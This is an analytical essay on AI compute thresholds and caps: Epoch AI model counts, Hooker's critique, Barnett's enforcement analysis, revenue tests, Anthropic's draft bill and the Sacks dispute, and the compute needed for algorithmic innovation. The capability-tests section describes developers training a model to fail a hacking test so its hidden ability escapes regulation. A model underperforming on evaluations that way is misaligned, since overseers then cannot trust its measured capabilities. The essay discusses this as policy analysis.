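GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. By June 2025 Epoch's count had reached 33.

To count the models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from seven companies with enough hardware to train one, including Google, OpenAI and ByteDance, and looked more briefly at other developers. It then searched public leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to exceed 10^25. This search becomes less useful as efficiency improves, since a high score no longer suggests a large training run. Kimi K2.5, for example, nearly matched GPT-5 but was trained with well under 10^25 FLOP. The number of models as capable as those on the 2025 list has therefore probably grown faster than the number above the threshold.

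The number of models above a fixed threshold can grow quickly, as it did for the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counts 2 models above it in 2017, 5 by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, along with 94 more that probably exceeded it but whose compute Epoch could not confirm. When the Commission adopted this threshold in 2025 to identify general-purpose models, developers had been training models above it for eight years.

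In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 would by 2030, based on projections of AI investment and of how compute is distributed between models. That is a more than twentyfold increase in four years, close to the 25-fold increase in models above 10^23 FLOP between 2020 and 2024. If the number grew by the same factor each year, it would reach about 45 in 2028.

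Far more models use a moderate amount of compute than come close to the largest run, so a fixed threshold covers many more models as the largest run grows. As an invented example, suppose that each year 5 new models use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one, and 15 more use between a hundredth and a tenth. When the largest run is 10^26 FLOP, only 5 of the year's models reach 10^25. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year, so the largest run takes about 20 months to grow tenfold. After that, 20 of each year's new models reach 10^25, even though the total number of new models has not changed.

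Such forecasts depend on training runs continuing to grow. According to Transformer, companies reportedly stopped getting good enough returns from larger pre-training runs from late 2024. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still projects that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest in 2025. Epoch's comparison with GPT-5 implies that xAI's Grok 4 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run in 2030 takes 1,000 times that, a run of 10^26 FLOP would be about one three-thousandth of its size, and a developer might use that much for an experiment.

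The counts overstate the extra work for American regulators, because the state laws put most of their duties on companies rather than models and exempt smaller companies from the heaviest duties. The AI Act has no revenue test for its systemic-risk duties, so they can apply to a start-up that trains a single model above 10^25 FLOP.

### Whether to raise the threshold or lower it

To keep a threshold matched to a given capability, a regulator has to lower it as algorithms improve. But Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms also put that capability within reach of more developers, including start-ups and university groups. Efficiency gains are therefore also a reason to raise the threshold, because continuing to lower it would eventually impose the duties on many organisations that can't easily afford them, and the regulator would have to supervise them all.

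If a threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP, a regulator that offset threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency would lower it to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. A regulator that instead raised it in line with the largest training runs, at fourfold growth a year, would set it at 1.6 × 10^26 after the same period, which is 144 times as high.

Heim and Koessler regard the rate of algorithmic progress as the upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall. It might need to fall more slowly if society learns to defend itself against a capability, or if closer study shows that a class of models is less dangerous than regulators feared when they set the threshold. By contrast, a regulator that raises the threshold only because hardware has become cheaper limits the burden on developers but accepts more risk.

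A fixed threshold falls relative to the frontier as developers train larger models. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP at the frontier and those between 10^26 and 10^27 above it. The European threshold was therefore meant to catch the best existing models, while the American one would catch only models larger than any yet trained. If Grok 4 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the frontier had risen about tenfold by the middle of 2025. The American threshold now catches frontier models, and the European one also catches models well below the frontier.

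Heim and Koessler think a fixed threshold conflicts with the AI Act, because they take its phrase "the most advanced" models to mean the most advanced at any given time. On that reading, the Commission should adjust the threshold as the most advanced models change. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act allows such a change but has no formula for making it automatically.

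### Wider access and better performance

Whether a regulator should follow the frontier or a known capability depends on who is likely to have the capability first and how long others take to catch up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer with a fixed budget can train a better model.

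They express both effects in one equation. If a developer invests i dollars in compute, the performance it gets is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Combined with threefold yearly gains in algorithms, this would reduce the cost of a $100 million model to about $5.6 million in two years. The developer that originally spent $100 million could then train a model that would have cost $1.8 billion at the start.

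As long as all developers have the same methods, the one with the most compute can train the most capable models. A dangerous capability is therefore likely to appear first in a very large training run and become available to smaller developers later. A compute threshold can help a regulator learn of the capability before those smaller developers have it.

How long that warning lasts depends on how fast efficiency improves. Suppose that today's largest run is at the threshold, that the largest runs grow fourfold a year, and that a dangerous capability currently needs ten times the threshold. Efficiency gains help the largest developer reach the capability, and they also reduce the compute that everyone else needs.

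| Efficiency gain per year | Largest developer can train it after | Others can train it below the threshold after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 11 months | 25 months |
| 6 times | 9 months | 15 months |
| 16 times | 7 months | 10 months |
| 60 times | 5 months | 7 months |

The interval shrinks from 14 months to about two. It could be even shorter, because the table uses the same rate for leaders and followers, and followers who can copy or distil an existing model probably progress faster. But Pilz and colleagues expect leading developers to keep some of their best methods secret, which would lengthen the interval.

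Their paper concludes that oversight of the largest developers can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time". During that time, the developers could share what they learn with governments and use their stronger models to prepare defences, for example by finding security flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. Preparing defences would help less in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. A developer can end this period immediately by releasing its model's parameters, since others can then use the model without paying to train their own.

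The leading developers' advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Handwriting recognisers have identified more than 99% of digits correctly since the early 2000s, so a developer gains almost nothing from using more compute on this task. If a dangerous task has a similar ceiling, a smaller developer's model could become as dangerous as a leading developer's, and a compute threshold set at the frontier would not cover it.

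A threshold that rises with the largest training runs makes sense for detecting new capabilities, but a threshold for tracking a capability that regulators already know to be dangerous has to fall. Transformer defends thresholds as a way to detect new capabilities and suggests raising them whenever testing finds nothing dangerous. It deliberately leaves open the question of how to track known dangerous capabilities.

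### Sara Hooker's case against thresholds

Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She headed Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, at the time. Cohere based a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, on her essay.

Much of her evidence concerns small models that do better than large ones. Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

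These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they look, because a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took more than twice as much compute to train. Still, Hooker attributes the trend to better data and training methods, and that explanation applies to compute as well as size.

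She also argues that nobody can justify a particular number. Scaling laws predict a model's loss reasonably well, but policymakers need to know when specific dangerous abilities will appear. Some abilities, such as writing code, have improved fairly predictably with compute, but others have improved erratically. Researchers also often fit their scaling laws to fewer than 100 models. None of the AI laws and orders she examined explains why its threshold is 10^25 or 10^26. Known faults of larger models, such as memorising private data, also appear at far smaller scales.

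Hooker argues that fixed limits suit quantities whose distribution is stable. Doctors can use a fixed birth weight to decide which babies need extra care because birth weights hardly change from year to year. The distribution of training compute is heavily skewed and changes quickly, so a threshold that only unusual models exceed one year may not distinguish them the next. She recommends thresholds that adjust automatically and an index that combines compute with other measures.

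She also thinks the rules are easy to exploit. A developer could have avoided the 2023 executive order's lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological sequence data to just under half of the training data. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded that threshold sixfold but didn't seem to pose a different kind of risk from earlier models. A general threshold can also penalise developers of multilingual models, who need extra compute for each language they add.

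Hooker says the rules did not specify how to count compute for mixture-of-experts models, and the choice of method can determine whether a model exceeds a threshold. If a regulator counted all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters for every token, the total would be about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the European threshold. The chips actually performed about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold.

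In their reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler accept that thresholds can become obsolete but say her essay lacks nuance about the purpose of thresholds and misrepresents the existing rules. If a threshold is only a first filter, as they recommend, developers of harmless models that exceed it face an assessment but can still release the models.

They also doubt that post-training will let small models overtake much larger ones. The estimates they cite equate such improvements to training with 5 to 20 times as much compute, but developers of larger models can use the same techniques and sometimes benefit more. A regulator could allow for future improvements by setting the threshold about ten times lower. Reasoning techniques have since produced a gain of roughly the size they cite, which Epoch AI estimates as a tenfold saving in pre-training. A single advance of that size could use up the regulator's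 allowance, and it equals the difference between the European and American thresholds.

Transformer replies that without a cheap filter, regulators would have to require dangerous-capability tests for every new model, including thousands that are very unlikely to be dangerous, and many start-ups could not afford them. It adds that other possible filters, such as the number of users, are available only after release. To account for reasoning models, it suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference.

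Hooker's strongest point is that no fixed number will keep matching the risk it was set for. Her critics largely agree, since Heim and Koessler expect regulators to revise thresholds. Compute would be useless as an early filter if small models acquired new capabilities before large ones, but her examples do not show this. Her 2024 objection that thresholds applied to almost no existing models and risked being "decorative" is also out of date. By the summer of 2025, the European threshold applied to 33 models, and the concern had become that it would apply to too many.

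### When caps meet small clusters

If a threshold misses a dangerous model, a regulator loses an early warning, but a cap on training compute that misses one has failed at its only purpose. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, examines how governments could lose the ability to enforce such a cap. He starts from the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would cap training compute at 10^24 FLOP.

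Barnett says a compute cap works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and if models trained below the cap are harmless. Efficiency gains threaten both conditions. Lowering the cap stops helping once a developer can train a dangerous model on chips that nobody monitors, or in the extreme case on a single consumer graphics card.

Scher's agreement would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If a dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP to train today, the formula from the start of this section gives the time until a developer can train it within the cap, and the time until a developer can train it in a year on 16 chips.

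| Efficiency gain per year | Within a cap of 10^24 FLOP | In a year on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 7.8 years |
| 6 times | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 16 times | 2.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 2.1 years |

Linking small clusters over the internet would shorten these times. If a group could combine ten clusters without losing speed, it would reach the same total about two years sooner at a growth rate of 3 times a year. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for the traffic such training produces, although Barnett thinks competent adversaries might hide this traffic.

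He concentrates on training because a finished model is much harder to contain. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. The model's parameters are easy to copy, and a government has no reliable way to prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy.

The fastest rows of the table probably overstate the danger under a cap that everyone obeys. MIRI's estimates of 16 to 60 times a year are for catch-up progress, and if nobody has trained the dangerous model, there is nothing to catch up with. The rate of progress at the frontier is more relevant and probably slower.

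The scale effect is less reassuring. A year of computing on 16 H100s provides more than ten times the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues treated as typical of a notable model in 2023, so methods that needed that much compute to show their advantage would still work on the small cluster.

Barnett's argument also assumes that efficiency keeps rising after the cap takes effect. He expects it to unless governments also restrict efficiency research, and he thinks some such restrictions would probably be necessary to hold back AI progress for more than a few months. The estimate of a few months depends on how close AI systems already are to being dangerous. If efficiency tripled each year, a capability that needed 10^27 FLOP would stay out of reach of a lawful training run for more than six years, while one that needed twice the cap would stay out of reach for less than eight months.

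Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so he advises governments to start tracking chips and AI capabilities before they need a cap. The case for early tracking is strongest for governments that want high confidence that no one, including a rival state, is training a dangerous model. Barnett says comprehensive monitoring is less relevant to rules that rely mainly on legal liability or on companies reporting the results of their own safety work, as most compute rules now in force do.

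## Ways to design thresholds that last longer

A legislature can let officials change a compute threshold, tie it to a changing quantity so that it adjusts automatically, or combine it with a second condition such as revenue. It can also regulate companies instead of models, or base the rule on tests of what a model can do. These designs differ in how much they reward saving compute, how developers might get around them, and whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply to it.

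### Numbers that officials can revise

The AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower the 10^25 threshold with a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months. The threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026. If the Commission wants to change it, it can get help from an AI Office of more than 125 people and a panel of 60 independent scientists who advise on classifying models, both described in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026).

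Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, by contrast, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution to change the definition of the models covered. Congress has not yet passed any compute threshold, so a design that relies on it to pass a new one every few years would probably leave the threshold unchanged.

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would require an Under Secretary of Commerce to review the thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, and an increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

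This limit can conflict with the bill's criteria. The Under Secretary must choose the level that best separates dangerous models from harmless ones, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, a dangerous capability that takes 9 × 10^26 FLOP at one review takes 10^26 at the next. The Under Secretary would then need to set a lower threshold to meet the criteria, but has no power to do so.

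*AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, describes an early analysis that called the bill awful because "the regulator could move the thresholds" and so threaten open models. The limit answers that objection, because under this text moving the thresholds could only release developers from duties.

Whether officials can raise or lower the threshold also affects the incentive to save compute. If they can lower it, a developer that gets just below it may be exempt only until the next revision, so the effort is less worthwhile. If they can only raise it, the exemption lasts as long as the developer's training runs don't grow. A developer slightly above the threshold could also lobby for an increase, which may be cheaper than improving its algorithms.

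A threshold that can only rise is easier to plan around, because a developer below it knows that only its own growth or a new statute can bring it under the law. European developers have less certainty, because the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on grounds such as its test results or number of users. That power helps catch efficient models, but developers can't predict a designation from compute alone.

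### Thresholds that move by themselves

Hooker recommended thresholds that adjust automatically. One way is to set the threshold relative to the largest current models. Suppose a law covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the previous year's largest run. If that run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the threshold rises to 4 × 10^26 FLOP the next year. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would be covered in the first year but not in the second, even without improving its algorithms. The rule therefore gives the developer a reason to delay the run as well as a reason to save compute.

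Developers normally want to report as few operations as possible. But if the threshold is tied to the compute used to train the largest models, a company with one very large model and several smaller ones might prefer to report a high figure for the largest, because that would lift the threshold above the others. A regulator could make the rule predictable by publishing the threshold each January, but it would need reliable figures from the leading companies, which mostly keep their training compute secret.

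A relative threshold can also use performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, so it meets this definition even though its pre-training took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. A model that performed equally well with less compute would still meet the definition.

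However, "a year behind" depends on the choice of benchmarks, and the gap was only two months on DeepSeek's own benchmarks. A developer also can't know when its rivals will release something better. When they do, older models drop out of the definition even if they are as dangerous as before. Losing those models matters less for an audit of leading companies, which is what Brundage and colleagues propose, than for a law meant to track a particular weapon-building skill.

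A threshold could fall as algorithms become more efficient, rather than rise with the largest models. Each year, the law would divide the threshold by the estimated efficiency gain, so that it kept covering models of the same capability. This is difficult because the estimates vary so much. The table starts from 10^26 FLOP and uses four yearly rates: the two ends of Epoch AI's 80% interval, its best guess of 10×, and the standard pre-training figure of 3×.

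| Estimated efficiency gain per year | Threshold after one year | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10 times | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| 50 times | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 × 10^22 FLOP |

After two years, the highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 625. The lowest is about an eighth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

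An accurate index would remove much of the reward for routine efficiency gains. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a developer needs 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a certain model. A year later, the developer needs only a third as much compute, but the threshold has also fallen to a third of its original level, so the model still uses 1.5 times the threshold. To get below the threshold, the developer would have to improve its efficiency more than 4.5-fold while the index rose threefold.

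The index would also give developers a new reason for secrecy. Researchers can only measure the gains they know about, and each published gain would lower the threshold for everybody. Congress could avoid this by writing a fixed schedule into the statute, such as halving the threshold every year. Developers could then know years ahead which training runs the law would cover, but the schedule would be wrong if efficiency rose faster or slower than legislators had assumed.

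### Adding revenue or research spending

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed combining compute and financial thresholds in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework would apply to developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research and development budget exceeds $1 billion. The revenue figure would rise with inflation, and a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that dangerous models may take fewer FLOP to train over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

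Four invented developers show how the conditions work together.

| Developer | Largest training run | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Does the framework apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $40 million | $150 million | No |
| Laboratory with no product | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | None | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Large company with very efficient methods | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | $3 billion | $2 billion | No |
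| Frontier company | 10^27 FLOP | $20 billion | $15 billion | Yes |

The start-up gains nothing by staying below 10^25 FLOP, because it would have no duties above it either. The frontier company would need to cut its largest run a hundredfold to avoid the duties, and no saving in compliance costs would justify that. The rule strengthens the incentive to save compute mainly for a large company whose biggest model is near 10^25 FLOP, like the one in the third row.

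The financial tests also create notches, though, and a spending test includes the cost of finding a better algorithm, which a compute threshold leaves out. Suppose a company has little revenue and spends $990 million a year on research and development, including $60 million on its largest training run. It hires a team for $45 million that halves the cost of the run. The company now uses half the compute for that run, but its total spending has risen to $1.005 billion, which takes it over the limit.

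The definitions of spending and revenue also matter. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on AI security and evaluation as spending, so a developer just below a spending threshold has a small incentive to do less safety testing. A search company whose results depend partly on AI could argue for years about how much of its advertising revenue is "AI-derived", the term Anthropic uses. The spending test limits this revenue problem, since a company that earns billions from AI usually also spends heavily on it.

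Companies can predict their finances fairly well, often better than the abilities of their next model. The FRONTIER Act would require a check on the first day of each month of a company's revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, so a fast-growing company could anticipate the duties. After qualifying, it would have at least 90 days to publish its safety framework.

The main weakness of revenue and spending tests is that a model's danger does not depend on its developer's size. A combined test would keep the regulator's workload manageable by exempting small developers, but it would also exempt one that used better algorithms to train a dangerous model.

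### David Sacks's objection

Anthropic later turned its framework into a draft bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, and Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the bill, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, responded the next day with a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed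 threshold, and argued that the costs would be harder for small developers to absorb than for large ones.

Sacks's factor of 100 is plausible for the largest training runs but unconfirmed, since the leading companies don't publish their training compute. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year from Grok 4's estimated 3 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, they would have reached about 1.7 × 10^27 by October 2026, or 170 times the threshold. The factor may be too high for some other leading models, since Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is only 6.6 times the threshold.

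He is also right that start-ups can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. It costs about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, or $17 million at the cost per operation DeepSeek reported for V3. If the bill relied on compute alone, it would apply to many companies that are far from the frontier.

Anthropic's framework uses revenue and spending tests as well as a compute threshold. A start-up that spends $17 million on a training run would have to spend the cost of 59 such runs every year to reach the $1 billion limit. EconoTimes reports Sacks's objection without mentioning the revenue and spending tests. The objection would be stronger against the AI Act, which uses the same compute threshold without a revenue test.

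The draft bill probably repeats the June framework's revenue and spending tests. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) attributes the tests to the framework and does not say whether the bill includes them. However, thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who calls the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the bill left out the tests, Sacks would have a much better case.

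The word "eventually" is the most defensible part of his objection. The $500 million limit would rise with inflation, but AI companies can grow far faster. A start-up with $20 million in AI revenue that triples it every year would pass $500 million in just under three years. By then it would hardly be a small business, but it might still be far behind the leading developers. The agency could address this by recommending higher limits in its yearly review.

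A larger problem is that a rich company with efficient methods can stay outside the framework, which covers only developers that exceed 10^25 FLOP, whatever their size. DeepSeek has already built a strong model, V4-Pro, with about that much compute. If efficiency keeps rising severalfold each year, the framework is more likely to miss capable models than to burden small companies.

Most other critics of the draft called it too weak. It would let the Commerce Department block a model only by persuading a federal court that a catastrophe was imminent, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, also objects that the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Since the bill would override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could make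 the rules stricter. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, says the FRONTIER Act grants very strong rulemaking powers and Anthropic's draft almost none. Without such powers, an agency that found a threshold out of date could do little about it. Bullock suggests the draft may grant so few because a president hostile to a particular AI company could abuse them.

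Anthropic has promised changes to its AI safety bill, but none to the compute threshold. The company will rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino also said it was probably time to re-evaluate the "risk thresholds", meaning the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion.

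### Regulating the developer

A law can go further than adding a revenue test by dropping the compute threshold altogether, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's entity-based approach. The law would then cover the large, efficient company in the table above.

Brundage and colleagues give another reason to examine companies as a whole. They argue that risk comes from the combination of a company's AI systems, its computing hardware and its management, and that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. An auditor who tests only one model could miss poor security around that model's parameters, or a more dangerous model that the company uses internally.

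Several proposals use compute to decide which companies to regulate and then apply some duties to everything those companies do. Anthropic's framework would require a risk report every six months covering all the models a developer offers to outside users and any much riskier ones it uses internally. Once a company has to write that report, making another model with less compute does little to reduce its duties. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as one that "has trained" a frontier model or begun to, with no expiry date. Under that wording, a company that later learned to do the same work with a tenth of the compute would still be a frontier developer.

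Any such rule gives a company a reason to move its AI research into a subsidiary with little revenue, or to pay an independent firm to train a model for it. The FRONTIER Act counts the revenue and spending of affiliates for this reason, but its definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers control "through an intermediary" but does not mention direct control. Read literally, it could leave out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, which is the most common kind. Sponsors could fix this with a few words, but an outside contractor would be harder to cover, because the company that pays for the model does not have to control the firm that trains it.

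A legislature could also regulate only the leading companies. In September, Sacks described Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly at the frontier and objected to their using evaluators "to police competitors who aren't even at the frontier", as quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). A law that covered only those two companies would address that objection, and both would know that it applied to them. But it would exempt developers only a few months behind, who may be less careful than the leaders and could reach the same capability before Congress had time to add them to the law.

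### Capability tests

A rule based on what a model can do measures something close to what regulators are worried about. It also changes which kind of evasion is worthwhile. Suppose one law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and another to models that score 60 or more on a test of hacking skill. A developer plans a model that would take 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and score 64, so both laws would apply. It considers three changes (all the figures are invented).

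| Change | Training compute | Test score | Compute law | Capability law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithm, same abilities | 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 64 | No longer applies | Still applies |
| Training the model to fail the test | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 52 | Still applies | No longer applies |
| Removing hacking material from the training data | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 45 | Still applies | No longer applies |

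Under the capability law, the better algorithm saves money on compute but does not change the developer's duties. The law therefore removes the extra reward for using less compute and instead rewards a low test score. Sometimes the regulator wants this, as when the developer removes hacking material from the training data and the model really is worse at hacking. But the developer can also lower the score by training the model to fail the test, and the ability may then come back when a user words the request differently or fine-tunes the model. A regulator cannot tell from the score alone which of these has happened.

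Evaluators can look for hidden ability by fine-tuning the model themselves or testing it without its safeguards, if they have enough access and a reason to look hard. Anthropic's framework suggests that the government rate evaluators on their rigour and, in important cases, assign highly rated ones to developers at random. This is meant to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which developers choose the most lenient evaluator. For example, if each evaluator independently has a 30% chance of placing a dangerous model below the line, a developer that can privately try four of them and publish the most favourable result has a 76% chance of avoiding the duties.

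The October draft left out much of this protection. Hashim notes that evaluators could certify themselves, and Bullock expects that without licensing they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Cimino said Anthropic was still considering how to prevent developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. The framework suggests replacing the compute threshold with capability tests later, but a law would need stronger rules for evaluators before making that change.

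Governments can also keep benchmark questions secret. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for classified benchmarks of cyber capability. Developers can't easily train a model to fail questions they have never seen, or tune it to do well on them for publicity. But they also can't run the test on early versions of a model to find out whether the rule will apply, and outside researchers can't check whether the benchmark measures anything useful. A government could reduce these problems by publishing similar practice questions and keeping the real ones secret.

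Even with a public test, a developer cannot be sure of a model's score before training it. The developer can estimate the score from smaller models, but some abilities appear abruptly as training compute grows. A capability rule is therefore a poor way to require precautions during the first training run that produces a dangerous ability, so a compute threshold is still useful as a first filter.

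Dario Amodei's latest proposal would move capability tests earlier. On 30 November he published five principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. His fifth principle would let the government block training or deployment when a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). If these limits apply to a company's existing models, the company can test those models before its next training run to find out whether it may proceed.

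These consequences are much heavier than having to publish a report, so they would also give developers more reason to seek a low score. A developer might accept an unfavourable test result if it only meant more paperwork, but would gain far more from a lenient evaluator if the result could stop its next training run. Amodei also proposes giving evaluators access similar to that of employees, so that they could see how a developer trained its model and whether it had tried to lower the score.

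## Limiting efficiency research itself

Developers subject to a cap on the size of training runs can still use their chips and staff to look for better algorithms. The lowest cap in the treaty proposals is 10^24 FLOP. A company with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed could complete a run of that size in about seven hours, or more than 1,200 such runs in a year. If it uses those runs to test new training methods, it may eventually learn to train the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent without exceeding the cap. How soon that happens depends partly on how much compute the search for better algorithms needs.

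### What past innovations took to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model for the original paper and noted the combined speed of the hardware. The table gives five of his examples, with hardware speed converted into H100 equivalents.

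| Innovation | What it does | Experiments, in FLOP | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Network design behind current language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Rescales a network's internal signals | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
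| ZeRO | Spreads the memory needed for training over many chips | Negligible | 50 |

About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if everyone had been limited to eight H100s. About half would also have been possible under a cap on total operations of around 10^21 FLOP, the amount OpenAI needed for GPT-2, which costs about $700 at Heim and Koessler's prices. Nine of the innovations took almost no operations. Several of these nine are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors had to check the speed on real hardware but did not have to train a model. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

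His count gives every innovation the same weight, although some matter far more than others. The Transformer took less than a third as much compute to develop as RMSNorm, but Gundlach and colleagues credit the move to Transformers with a 352-fold gain at the scale of a 2023 model, and RMSNorm with a 1.09-fold gain. A cap that blocked half of the innovations might therefore block much more or much less than half of the progress.

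The catalogue also leaves out failed experiments, the methods of companies that keep their research secret, and later work to confirm that an innovation still works in bigger models, which can take a lot of compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites practitioners who say many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly. On the other hand, researchers with little compute would probably run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner, so the historical figures may exceed what the innovations required.

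The compute used to develop algorithmic innovations is rising too. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the number of operations used grew 2.5-fold a year and the amount of hardware grew 2.1-fold, while computing speed per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. But the trend may partly reflect how much compute researchers had rather than how much they needed, since those with more hardware ran bigger experiments.

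*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3's short training run to argue that better algorithms would keep improving capabilities even if compute stopped growing. But the final run shows only that the finished method needs little compute. It doesn't show how much compute was used to develop that method.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

A company with less compute for experiments could hire more researchers to design them better. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is how much a company changes its mix of compute and staff when their relative price changes. If wages double relative to the price of compute and σ is 2, the company uses four times as much compute per researcher. If σ is 0, the mix stays the same. Economists call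 two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

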